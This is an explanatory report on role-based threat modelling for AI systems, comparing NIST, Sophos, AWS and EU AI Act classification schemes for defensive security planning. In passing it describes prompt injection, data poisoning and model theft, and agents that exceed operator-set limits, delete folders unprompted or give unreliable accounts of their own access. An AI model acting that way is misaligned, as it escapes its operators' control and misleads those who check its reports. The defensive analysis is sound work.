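# Threat modelling AI systems by their role in an organisation

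## Threat modelling and the five roles an AI system can hold

Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could suffer or cause harm, and deciding what to do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* describes it as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about its security and privacy. The representation can be simple. Many teams draw boxes for the parts of a system and arrows for the data that moves between them, then discuss each arrow in turn.

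Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that threat modelling developed around software with predictable inputs and outputs, whereas a generative AI system can give different answers to the same input. Threat modelling is also harder for AI because one system often does several jobs in the same organisation. A language model that drafts letters for staff may also read customer files, send email without a person checking it, run on another company's servers and be a target for criminals. Role-based threat modelling starts by naming these functions and sorting them into five roles: target, tool, actor, data processor and supply-chain component. No published standard appears to use exactly these five, although several published schemes include some of them.

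### The four questions

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) sets out four questions that Shostack says organise most modern work in the field. For example, a housing association might use an AI assistant on its repairs mailbox to read tenants' messages, look up their tenancy records and draft replies, which a member of staff then sends.

To answer "What are we working on?", the team describes the system as it really runs, which may differ from the design documents. For an AI system, Microsoft wants the description to cover which outside data enters and how far the organisation trusts it, which other software the system can operate, and where a person must approve a step. An asset is anything the organisation wants to protect. The housing association's assets include the tenancy records and tenants' trust in the replies they get. Microsoft thinks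 teams often neglect assets like trust. A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the organisation trusts to different degrees. The mailbox has an obvious one, because anyone who knows the address can send text to the model.

The answers to "What can go wrong?" are threats. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, and adds that some security communities use the word for the person who takes the action. A tenant might write a message that tricks the assistant into revealing a neighbour's details. Threats can also be unintentional. The assistant might draft a reply telling a tenant with a gas leak to wait three days, and a hurried staff member might send it without reading it. Microsoft wants teams to model this kind of overreliance as well as deliberate attacks.

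The answer to "What are we going to do about it?" is a set of controls and response paths. A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes a harm less likely or smaller, such as restricting the assistant to the records of the tenant who wrote in. A response path sets out who leads after an incident, what they contain first, what they preserve and whom they notify.

Few teams can deal with every threat at once, and many rank them by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft rejects this for systems that run at very large scale. It would rank threats by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the kind of response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. In a service that handles two billion interactions a day, a failure that occurs once in a million interactions happens two thousand times a day. The housing association, with perhaps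 500 messages a day, would meet the same failure about once in five and a half years. Microsoft's argument therefore applies most strongly to the company that runs the service, and a small customer can still reasonably give likelihood some weight, at least where nobody's life depends on the answer.

Answering "Did we do a good job?" requires records or test results that show whether a control works, or what happened in an incident. Microsoft's examples include logs of prompts, records that tie each action to its source, and signals that untrusted data influenced an output. The Threat Modeling Manifesto changes the wording to a "good enough job". Shostack + Friends Blog's *The Four Question Framework for Threat Modeling* calls rephrasing a common mistake, because Shostack chose the words to allow many kinds of answer. Still, the Manifesto's version has some merit for AI systems. Microsoft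 regards some leftover risk as normal in a system whose behaviour varies, and a team that expects leftover risk has to decide how much to accept.

### Threats to a system and threats from it

The phrase "AI threat" is ambiguous, which matters most when a team asks what can go wrong. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* notes that some people mean threats to a machine-learning system, others mean threats from it, and a few mean the threat to their own jobs. One of the blog's diagrams shows threats to the system, including theft of the model and prompt injection (text that a model follows as an instruction against its operator's wishes). A companion diagram shows a threat from the system, in which someone asks it to write an email and gets back a phishing message, a fraudulent email that tricks its reader into handing over money or passwords. Shostack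 kept the two diagrams as similar as he could so that the direction of the harm would stand out.

A manager who asks for protection against "AI threats" could mean attacks on the company's AI systems or attacks made using AI, and the measures against each have little in common. Securing the company's own model does not protect an accounts clerk from a convincing fake invoice that a fraudster wrote with someone else's model.

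Both directions can also occur in one event. Hostile Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up their racist language and then produced abuse that other people had to read. The blog's remaining diagrams deal with training data, and one of them covers Tay. Shostack concedes that this diagram probably gets the mechanism wrong, but he cares more that no process checked the quality of the data.

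Classifying a harm as coming "from" an AI system doesn't show who was in charge. A fraudster might order a phishing message from a chatbot, or an automated assistant might forward a confidential file that nobody asked it to send. Investigators would look for a person in the first case and examine the assistant's permissions in the second. To plan for both, a team needs finer categories than harm "to" and harm "from" an AI system.

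### The five roles

A role is the function an AI system has for a given organisation in a given use or event.

| Role | Definition | Question that identifies it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Someone attacks the system, to corrupt, steal, mislead or disable it | Who would gain by attacking this system, and how could they reach it? | Fraudsters make small test payments to learn what a bank's fraud-detection model lets through |
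| Tool | A person directs the system to an end, whether that person is staff, a defender or an attacker | Who is directing it, and to what end? | An employee asks a chatbot to shorten a report |
| Actor | The system chooses and carries out steps itself, using access an organisation gave it | What can it do without a person choosing each step? | A scheduling assistant reads a manager's mail, moves meetings and sends the invitations |
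| Data processor | The system receives, stores, retrieves or outputs personal or confidential data | Whose data goes in, stays there or comes out? | A transcription service records a disciplinary meeting |
| Supply-chain component | The organisation takes the model, dataset, library, connector or hosted AI service from someone else | Which parts does another organisation make, run or change? | A shop's website chat runs on a model that an outside company hosts |

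Whether an AI system is a tool or an actor depends on who chooses the steps. Someone who asks for a draft, reads it and decides what to do with it is using the system as a tool. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending email or running code. It becomes an actor when it chooses the steps itself and carries them out through the organisation's accounts. Calling it an actor implies nothing about consciousness, intention or legal responsibility. "Actor" here also differs from "threat actor", which in security usually means a human attacker or group of attackers.

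The term "data processor" can also be misread, because in European data protection law it means a party, usually a company, that handles personal data on another party's behalf. In this report, the role describes what software does with data, whatever the legal status of the companies involved, and it covers trade secrets as well as personal information.

The supply-chain component role describes where a system came from, while the other roles describe how it is used or what is done to it, so a system often holds this role alongside others. The transcription service in the table is a data processor, and if the employer rents it from a supplier, it is also a supply-chain component. If it also decides who receives the minutes and emails them out, it is an actor as well, and the employer has three sets of problems to consider.

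### Whose role, and when

A hosted model is a product to the company that makes it and a supply-chain component to the company that rents it. The maker can examine the training data and alter the model, but the customer may see only an interface, a contract and whatever documents the maker publishes.

In a paper on power dynamics in threat modelling, Shostack compares the people who create a system with those who had no part in creating it, such as scientists, consumers comparing products, or people examining a system that a government is introducing. He looks at how these outsiders' different information, skills and choices affect the methods they can use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project that adapts its catalogue of security controls to AI, which the federal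 government now calls "super intelligence". The project proposes several use cases for organisations that use models or agents and one for developers.

An AI system's role can also change from one event to the next. An office chatbot is a tool when a clerk uses it to draft a letter, but becomes a target when an outsider tries to extract its confidential instructions. An inventory entry that reads "chatbot: tool" is therefore incomplete unless it records who uses the chatbot and for what. The roles apply even to systems the organisation has never bought. When a criminal writes a phishing email with a public chatbot, the chatbot is the criminal's tool, and the company that receives the email has a threat to plan for even if it owns no AI.

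### Earlier ways of sorting computers by their part in a crime

Donn Parker, a researcher at the Stanford Research Institute, sorted computers by role half a century ago for a similar purpose. Parker (1975), in *Computer Abuse Perpetrators and Vulnerabilities of Computer Systems*, recommended studying past abuse as a basis for threat and risk studies that lead to safeguards. Rabjohn (1976), in a review of Parker's 1976 book *Crime by Computer*, lists the four kinds of abuse Parker described. The computer could be the target of an attack, sometimes with guns; the environment that made familiar crimes such as embezzlement possible; the active instrument of a crime; or a symbol used to intimidate or deceive, as when a stack of printout overawes a jury. In *Computer Crime*, a February 1979 television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Parker named these roles object, subject, instrument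 or tool, and symbol.

Parker's "object" is today's target, and his "instrument" is today's tool. His "subject", which he illustrated with electronic money, is closest to the data processor, because both concern the valuable material inside the machine. His "symbol" matches none of the five roles, although an office worker who defers to a confident-sounding chatbot is somewhat like the jury facing the printout. Parker had no supply-chain category, but he described the problem when he told viewers that in a Trojan horse attack, a criminal hides secret code in somebody else's program and the program's owner unknowingly runs it.

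Parker did not include the role of actor. Rabjohn thought the book's clearest message was that individuals, not machines, commit these crimes, and Philip Manuel, a US Senate investigator, told the 1979 audience that computer crime "remains a people crime". That was reasonable for the computers of the time.

The roles were hard to separate from the start. *Computer Crime* (1980), a law review article with similar headings, puts the theft of computer time under "instrument", next to murder by sabotaging the computer that controls a life-support system. But stealing computer time takes something from the computer's owner, so "object" would fit at least as well.

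In *Artificial intelligence and crime*, Hayward and Maas (2021) add the actor role by dividing the field into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI, which closely match tool, target and actor. In a Portuguese republication, *Inteligência Artificial e Crime*, Hayward and Maas (2026) caution that they wrote the text in 2020, before much of the technology's recent progress. Their division omits the data processor and the supply-chain component, which is natural in criminology because it starts from an offence. An organisation also has to prepare for leaks that no offender caused and supplier updates that break something.

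Later authors have divided the subject differently. *The New Actor* (2025) uses the terms AI-facilitated crimes, AI-target attacks and AI-enabled crimes, and adds AI to criminology's traditional list of perpetrator, victim and justice system. In *AI crime*, written for the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, Maras (2026) discusses criminals who use AI to commit crimes "against the machine". The wording is close to Hayward and Maas's "crimes against AI", but they mean attacks on an AI, whereas Maras means crimes in which AI is the tool and the victim can be any computer system.

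### "Super intelligence" in US documents

US federal agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" since President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026. According to the order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, the old name no longer fits today's leading systems. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump himself complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

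The order defines super intelligence (SI) as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is broadly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. As Space.com's article *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* notes, a system can therefore carry the new name without having gained any new ability. A spam filter that learns from examples meets the federal definition, but it falls far short of the older meaning, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives as a theoretical stage at which machines surpass human abilities in every domain.

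Official guidance now uses both old and new terms because the order does not change earlier documents. NIST renamed its control overlays on 20 October 2026 but left its existing publications unchanged. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) warns that a federal document that doesn't mention artificial intelligence may be using the new terms, so anyone looking for US guidance on AI security has to search for both. The old and new terms could still come to mean different things. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private companies, but requires the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition by late November 2026, which only Congress could enact.

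## Choosing a classification scheme

Several published schemes sort AI systems, or incidents involving them, by something like a role, but they serve different kinds of work. A security manager planning next year's spending, an analyst who has to label an incident within the hour, and a lawyer who wants to know which company must fix a fault each need a different list. None of the main schemes covers all five roles, so an organisation does best to start from the decision it has to make.

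### Planning security work

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025; NIST IR 8596) builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of security outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It groups the ways AI affects those outcomes into three "focus areas". Secure covers the organisation's own AI systems, including their data, their supply chains and the other systems they rely on. Defend covers AI that helps the security team, for instance by picking out the serious alerts from many trivial ones. Thwart covers attacks that other people carry out using AI.

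Secure therefore covers AI as a target and as a supply-chain component, and part of its role as a data processor. Defend and Thwart both treat AI mainly as a tool, used by defenders in Defend and by attackers in Thwart. The areas overlap. For example, a system that sorts security alerts belongs under Defend because of its job, and under Secure because an attacker who could mislead it could also avoid detection. Megas and colleagues expect this overlap, since AI-enabled defences work better when the AI behind them is well secured.

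The actor role has no focus area of its own. The draft lists agents among the components to secure. This suits an agent that somebody attacks, but fits poorly when an agent uses its authorised access to make a damaging payment. Many commenters on the draft raised agents, and NIST (2026) devoted part of a May working session to adding considerations and use cases for them. The profile does not cover harms outside cybersecurity, so it offers little help if, for example, a clerk sends out a letter containing a deadline that a chatbot invented.

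The draft also gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each focus area. It drew more than 1,400 comments, and according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for an April working session, readers found the priorities unclear and asked what it meant when one outcome had different priorities in different areas. NIST now prefers to drop the numbers, partly because a hospital and a shop would reasonably rank the same outcomes differently. Readers also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which marks the places where AI changes nothing. NIST would reword it but keep the idea, which is useful for anybody sorting systems by role. Encrypting a stored model is no different from encrypting any other stored file, so putting the model in a new category shouldn't create a second encryption procedure.

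NIST's control overlays, formerly called COSAiS and now COSIS, help with a more detailed decision. Each overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, with advice on adapting them to a particular kind of system. NIST proposes overlays for five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents working together, and the work of AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes predictive AI as using past data to forecast outcomes, for example to screen job applications or assess borrowers.

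The first four use cases are defined by technology and the fifth by what an organisation does, so a company that builds its own agent belongs in two of them. NIST's annotated outline for the predictive AI overlay (2026) allows for this by letting organisations combine overlays. Under the outline, the project team will choose controls by matching the attacks and mitigations in NIST's existing catalogue of attacks on machine learning to controls in SP 800-53. It will then identify the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailor its selection to the use case. For example, the "least privilege" control gives each user or program only the access it needs, and the tailored text extends this rule to models and the automated pipelines that feed them.

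The method serves the target role best because it starts from attacks, though its two agent use cases cover the actor role more fully than the Cyber AI Profile does. Individual controls address personal data and suppliers. For example, the candidates for the predictive overlay include one control that reduces the personal information used in testing and training, and another that records where components came from. The method doesn't cover an attacker's chatbot, since a company can't apply controls to a system it doesn't run. The outline assumes that the organisation has already put in place NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, so a small firm that hasn't would need to finish a good deal of ordinary security work before an overlay was much use to it.

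Both projects are behind the dates NIST gave. In its January 2026 outline, NIST planned to release drafts of IR 8605, which explains the method, and IR 8605A, on predictive AI, by the third quarter of the federal fiscal year, which ended in June. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected the next draft of the profile and the predictive overlay in the summer, and the overlay for agents by early autumn. On 14 November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the profile's project page under its new name, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the December 2025 draft. On 2 December, NIST's overlay page listed no draft of IR 8605. An organisation can already group its systems by the five use cases, but for now it has to pick most of the controls itself.

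### Labelling an incident

The role assigned to an AI system during planning may not match its role in an actual incident. The NIST slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, May 2026) therefore treat the AI's role as specific to the event. The AI can be a victim or target, a deceiver, or a force multiplier. A deceiver may write better phishing messages for an attacker or serve as a defender's honeypot, a decoy system that lures intruders. A force multiplier runs an attacker's campaign automatically or helps a defender spot intrusions.

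This scheme is the closest to the five roles, because it ties the role to an event and lets the same role serve either side. It is also the least developed, taking up a few lines on a slide. Its categories overlap. An AI that writes ten thousand personal phishing emails is both deceiving people and multiplying the attacker's effort, whereas in the five-role scheme it would only be the attacker's tool. However, "deceiver" covers something the five roles lack. It is close to the "symbol" in Parker's old list, the computer whose output people trust because of where it came from.

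Nelson notes that the victim or target role fits the working definition of an incident that NIST shares with a playbook from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and that the deceiver role does not. A company that loses money to an AI-written email has still been defrauded, but under that definition the AI's part in the fraud would not make it an AI incident. Nelson leaves open what NIST should advise when only the attacker has used AI. The current edition of NIST's incident guidance, SP 800-61, does not assume that the defender has any AI.

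None of Nelson's three roles describes an agent that harms the organisation it works for. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA supplied a category in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent breaks the limits its operator set by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The agencies wrote this voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although they say it may also suit those that deploy them.

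National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which the system is the target, from control incidents, in which it is the source. The distinction depends on causes that an analyst may not know at first. Suppose an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger. If it was following hidden instructions in a web page, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and the agent is a target as well as an actor. If nobody told it to send the file, the event is a control incident, but the outgoing mail log would look the same. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may adopt the division in SP 800-61, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

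Security companies have their own labels. In Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, the company's researchers divide attacks into malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI. They subdivide malicious use by how much of the attack the AI carries out. Under malicious targeting they put four groups:

- A coding agent installs a compromised software package in the course of its work.
- Criminals pass off malware as a popular AI program.
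- Someone poisons a model or the data it learns from or looks up.
- Attackers go after the model itself, for example by questioning it until they can build a copy, or by working out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

Sophos separates malicious use from malicious targeting because they call for different defences. Malicious use is largely a problem of volume and speed, and existing detection tools may catch much of it, because a malicious file is still malicious whoever wrote it. Malicious targeting has more to do with trust and suppliers, and the researchers think policy and secure design usually address it better. They intend the taxonomy to give a new incident a "fast, unambiguous label" before the analyst turns to a more detailed catalogue.

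The labels are sometimes ambiguous. Sophos files fake AI programs advertised by criminals under targeting, even though the victim is a person who wanted to download the real program. No AI system is attacked, and the fake need not contain any AI. In another case, an attacker hijacks a company's AI workflow to send harmful content to the people who use it. Sophos files this under malicious use, but the attacker has to target the AI before using it. An analyst with the five roles could record the AI as both target and tool, which is slower but loses less information. Sophos describes the taxonomy as unfinished. Some of its categories cover attacks that the company believes are still theoretical, such as malware that carries its own language model, so an attack isn't necessarily common because it has a category.

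Every threat in the Sophos scheme also requires an attacker. That is natural for a security company, but it leaves out employees who rely on wrong answers, agents that delete folders unprompted, and accidental leaks.

### The organisation's role

The schemes so far sort attacks, systems or security work. Others, such as the Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sort by who owns or controls the AI. The matrix has five scopes. In the first, staff use a public consumer app. In the second, the organisation buys business software with generative AI built in. In the third, it builds an application on somebody else's model. In the fourth, it further trains somebody else's model on its own data, and in the fifth, it trains a model from scratch. With each successive scope, the organisation controls more of the system and takes on more of the security work.

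The matrix handles the supply-chain component better than any scheme above, because it shows buyers how much they can inspect and change. However, the scope number doesn't indicate what the system does. A customer could build two applications on the same hosted model, one that suggests replies and one that issues refunds without human approval, and both would fall in scope three.

Legal and contractual schemes classify only the organisations. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider is broadly a party that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Shared-responsibility models, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's, divide the security work between the companies that supply a service and their customers.

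These legal roles are separate from the AI's own role, though the two are easy to confuse. The housing association with an AI assistant on its repairs mailbox is a deployer, and a company that sells the assistant under its own name is a provider. Those labels stay the same whether a fraudster tricks the assistant or the assistant sends a tenancy record to the wrong person by itself. But the assistant's role differs between the two events, and so does the first thing the association should do. An organisation's legal role can also change while the software works as before. For example, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market generally takes on a provider's duties.

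NIST has faced the same question while revising the Cyber AI Profile. Its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a May working session proposes naming four groups of people: developers, deployers, those who govern the organisation, and end users. NIST could then attach a group to each security outcome, which would let an organisation show an auditor that somebody is responsible for every activity. But NIST also notes that job titles vary so much that fixed labels could make the profile rigid and complicated. The proposed groups already overlap, since end users have their own group but also appear among the examples of deployers.

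The word "actor" has two meanings here. In NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the source of the four groups, an "AI actor" is a person or organisation. In the list of five roles, the actor is the software. An inventory that uses both meanings should have one column for the AI's role and another for the group the organisation belongs to.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it sorts | Decision it serves | Roles it leaves out or covers thinly |
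|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (Megas and colleagues) | Security outcomes, in three focus areas | Where AI should change a security programme | Actor; tool, when staff make honest mistakes with it; data processor, where the harm isn't a security failure |
| Incident roles (Nelson) | The AI's part in one event | Which incidents need new guidance | Data processor; supply-chain component; actor, when it harms its own operator |
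| Use and targeting (Sophos) | Attacks, by whether AI is the means or the victim | How to label an attack on arrival | Tool in the hands of staff; actor without an attacker; data processor, when the leak is accidental |
| Control overlays (NIST) | Systems by technology, plus developers | Which SP 800-53 controls to apply | Tool in an attacker's hands; data processor and supply-chain component, which appear only through individual controls |
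| AWS scoping matrix | Generative AI, by how much the customer controls | How much of the security work falls to the customer | Actor; tool in an attacker's hands |
| Provider and deployer (EU AI Act) | Organisations | Who has which legal duties | All five, because it does not sort what the AI does |

Most of these schemes come from cybersecurity and, as the last column shows, work best where there is an attacker. They are weakest on ordinary use by staff and accidental exposure of data, which many organisations will face long before anyone tries to steal a model. The five roles cover these cases but have no ready-made list of controls, so an organisation that sorts by role will still need the overlays, or something like them, to choose specific controls.

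### Assets, lifecycle stages and layers

Security teams had other ways of dividing up a system before anyone proposed roles, and each helps them find things they would miss with the others. One of the two examples in NIST's predictive AI outline is a good test case. In it, an employer uses a model to scan applicants' CVs, predict who will succeed and automate the first round of screening. After interviewing and hiring, the employer updates the model with the results.

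Sorting by asset produces a list of what the employer has to protect: the CVs, the scores, the model, its settings and the records of past hires. This is the best way to find assets that are no longer in use. An old copy of the training data on a forgotten server plays no part in today's screening, so a team that asks what the AI does may never think of it. But the list covers only what the employer owns, so it leaves out the chatbot that an applicant uses to invent a work history.

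Sorting by lifecycle stage follows the system through time. NIST uses three stages: training, deployment and maintenance. The outline marks each control with the stages where it applies. In the CV example, the maintenance stage needs the most attention because each round of hiring feeds the next version of the model, so bad data from one spring's applicants could affect people who apply a year later. Someone who looks only at the running system could miss this, even if they correctly classify it as a target and a data processor. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) gives the general reason for looking at every stage. Attackers poison data during training and inject prompts after deployment, and a defence that works at one stage may do nothing at another.

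A layered diagram shows where systems share parts. Infosecurity Magazine describes MAESTRO, a method for agents and other complex AI systems, as breaking a system into layers such as infrastructure, models, agents and plugins. If the CV screener and a payroll assistant use the same plugin to look up staff records, the diagram makes it obvious that one flaw would affect both, which two separate role assessments might not show. The diagram shows less about consequences, because the same layers could support a system that drafts job advertisements and one that rejects applicants, and the second can do far more harm to a person.

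Roles are most useful for working out how people use a system and which outside parties are involved. To classify a CV screener by role, an employer has to check whether a recruiter reads the rejected CVs or just accepts the score, because the screener is a tool in the first case and an actor in the second. The employer also has to consider the applicant's chatbot and the supplier that hosts the model. Roles lack technical detail, so classifying the screener as a target shows that someone may attack it but little about how.

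The usual reference for how attacks are carried out is MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Sophos counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 version, where a tactic is broadly what the attacker is trying to do at one step and a technique is a way of doing it. ATLAS concentrates on attacks against AI and gives less coverage to attacks that use AI. Cisco's framework, by Chang and colleagues, is finer, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It also has 25 categories of harmful content that users might enter or a model might produce. These categories cover cases that role-based sorting handles poorly, such as a chatbot that gives abusive answers, which fits none of the five roles neatly. The framework places each technique under a single objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several. Role-based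 sorting has the same problem and handles it by allowing several roles at once.

Chang and colleagues also rate Cisco's framework and its rivals on seven points, including content safety, supply chains and multi-agent systems. Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven, and no other gets more than one. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and part of it is out of date. ATLAS gets a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, but Sophos notes that updates during 2026 have added coverage of agents. The seven points are more useful as a list of questions to ask about any framework, including Cisco's.

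An organisation can combine several methods. Infosecurity Magazine matches existing frameworks to the four questions of threat modelling: MAESTRO for what the team is working on, ATLAS for what can go wrong, the AIDEFEND collection of defences for what to do about it, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for whether the team did a good enough job. Between the first two questions, once the team has described the system, it can use the roles to choose which catalogues to consult. A team whose main worry is staff who trust a summariser too much can skip most of ATLAS, while one with a public-facing chatbot will need it early. For a system that learns from its own results, like the CV screener, the team should repeat the exercise for each lifecycle stage.

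### Evidence that the schemes work

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of these schemes improves security, or whether two assessors using the same scheme would classify a system the same way. The only support for them is argument and feedback. Sophos argues that a claim such as "AI-related incidents are up 300%" means nothing if the count mixes AI-written phishing emails with coding agents that install compromised software. That is a good reason to have categories, but it doesn't show that analysts apply Sophos's categories consistently. The awkward cases of the fake AI program and the hijacked workflow suggest that they might not.

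There is more feedback on NIST's profile, but it comes from people who read a draft, not from measuring what happened when organisations used it. The confusion over priorities matters because people who can't tell what a "2" means are unlikely to act on it consistently. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* that participants in a January workshop wanted a consistent AI taxonomy, and use cases to make the guidance easier to apply.

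Testing whether assessors agree would take little effort. Two assessors would read the same descriptions of, say, 100 AI systems and separately mark which of the five roles each system holds. The raw agreement rate could mislead, because common roles produce agreement by chance. If each assessor marked 90 of the 100 systems as tools at random, they would still agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the assessors agreed on 86 systems, kappa would be (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, which is poor on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Because a system can hold several roles, the assessors would need a separate kappa for each role. They would probably disagree most about the line between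 tool and actor.

Agreement alone would not make a scheme useful, because people can consistently apply a category that helps nobody. A stronger trial would give some teams the five roles and others only the four questions, have both model the same systems, and compare the threats they found with a list that independent experts drew up beforehand. It would also have to record the hours each team spent, since a longer checklist may turn up more threats only because teams spend more time on it.

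## Assigning roles to a system and keeping them current

An organisation can assign the roles in five steps. It lists its AI systems, draws a diagram of each one, records what each can reach, asks the role questions, and writes down the answers with evidence. Most of the effort goes into finding out what the systems really do, and somebody has to repeat part of that work whenever a system changes.

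### The procedure

The list has to include systems that nobody approved. An employee may paste contracts into a free chatbot, or a supplier may switch on an AI feature in software the organisation has used for years, and purchase records won't show either. Expense claims, sign-in logs and web traffic will reveal some of these systems. Asking staff will reveal more, provided they don't get into trouble for answering honestly. For agents, six national cyber agencies recommend a stricter method in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The organisation keeps a registry of agents, regularly compares it with the agents that are running, and refuses access to any agent missing from it. This works for software that needs credentials on the organisation's own systems, but it won't catch the free chatbot, because an employee can paste text into a web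 page without them.

The next step is to draw each system's data flows and trust boundaries. Microsoft treats the assembly of the prompt as a separate security boundary. At this stage, software combines the user's message, any retrieved documents and the operator's instructions into a single input for the model. In the housing association's repairs assistant, this puts a stranger's email next to a confidential tenancy record, which a diagram with one arrow from "tenant" to "model" would not show. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) advises teams that use a ready-made model to include the collection of its training data in the diagram, even though the provider collected it. The customer may know little about that step, but it can ask the supplier.

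The team then records five things about each system.

| Item | What to record | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everyone and everything that can put text, files or images into the system | Connector settings, prompt templates |
| Stored data | Prompts, outputs, uploaded files and memory, and how long each stays | Retention settings, a sample of the stored files |
| Credentials | Every account, key and token the system uses | Export from the system that manages accounts |
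| Possible actions | What those credentials allow, with reading and writing listed separately | Permission lists, tool settings, action logs |
| Suppliers | Who makes, hosts or can change each part | Contracts, version settings |

The entry for possible actions should cover everything the permissions allow, including actions the team never intends to use. The agencies' examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard need particular care, because their list of tools may have a single entry, "computer", which covers whatever a person could do at the same machine.

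The team can use this record to ask the identifying question for each role at each interface, meaning each point where data or commands enter or leave the system. The repairs assistant is a target at the mailbox, a data processor where it looks up tenancy records, a supply-chain component where it calls a model that another company hosts, and a tool where a member of staff reads its drafts. It is not an actor at any interface until somebody turns on automatic sending.

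The register should list every role that applies, with an owner and evidence for each. The owner should be a named person who would notice if the entry stopped being true, probably the head of repairs for the repairs assistant. The evidence should be something another person can open and check, such as a dated export of the assistant's permissions. An agent's description of its own access doesn't count as evidence. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on logs that the agent cannot write to.

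If nobody can produce the system's permission list, the cautious choice is to record the system as an "actor" until somebody does. NHI Management Group, an industry group concerned with the accounts and keys software uses, recommends a similar default for agents that handle regulated data, financial actions or changes to live systems.

### Several roles at once

Roles apply to each interface and use of a system rather than to the whole product, because one product can have several roles. An office chatbot, for example, can be a tool for a clerk and a target for an outsider. A single label is even less informative when agents call other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a person who asks a chatbot a medical question, which it passes to a specialist medical agent. The chatbot serves the person and is itself a user of the medical agent. NHI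 Management Group recommends classifying each boundary between agents separately.

A system with several roles is exposed to the failures of each, and to some that depend on two roles together. The six agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action. A team that had recorded only the "actor" role might have limited the agent's payments without ever checking the minor tool, and one that had recorded only "supply-chain component" might have vetted the tool without limiting what it could reach.

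When a system holds all five roles, the team needs to decide what to work on first. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how far harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, because averaging the scores could hide it. An agent that scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on reversibility averages 14 ÷ 12, or about 1.17, which would look like low risk even though its mistakes are permanent.

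Liu and colleagues also compute an average, which they say helps to separate medium risk from low. Under their published rules it can't, because one score of 2 already makes an agent medium-risk, and an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or higher. The top tier also fills up quickly, which is a bigger practical problem. Access to regulated data scores a 3, so an assistant that drafts letters from such data lands in the same tier as an agent that pays invoices unattended. Both need attention, but the tier doesn't indicate which to address first.

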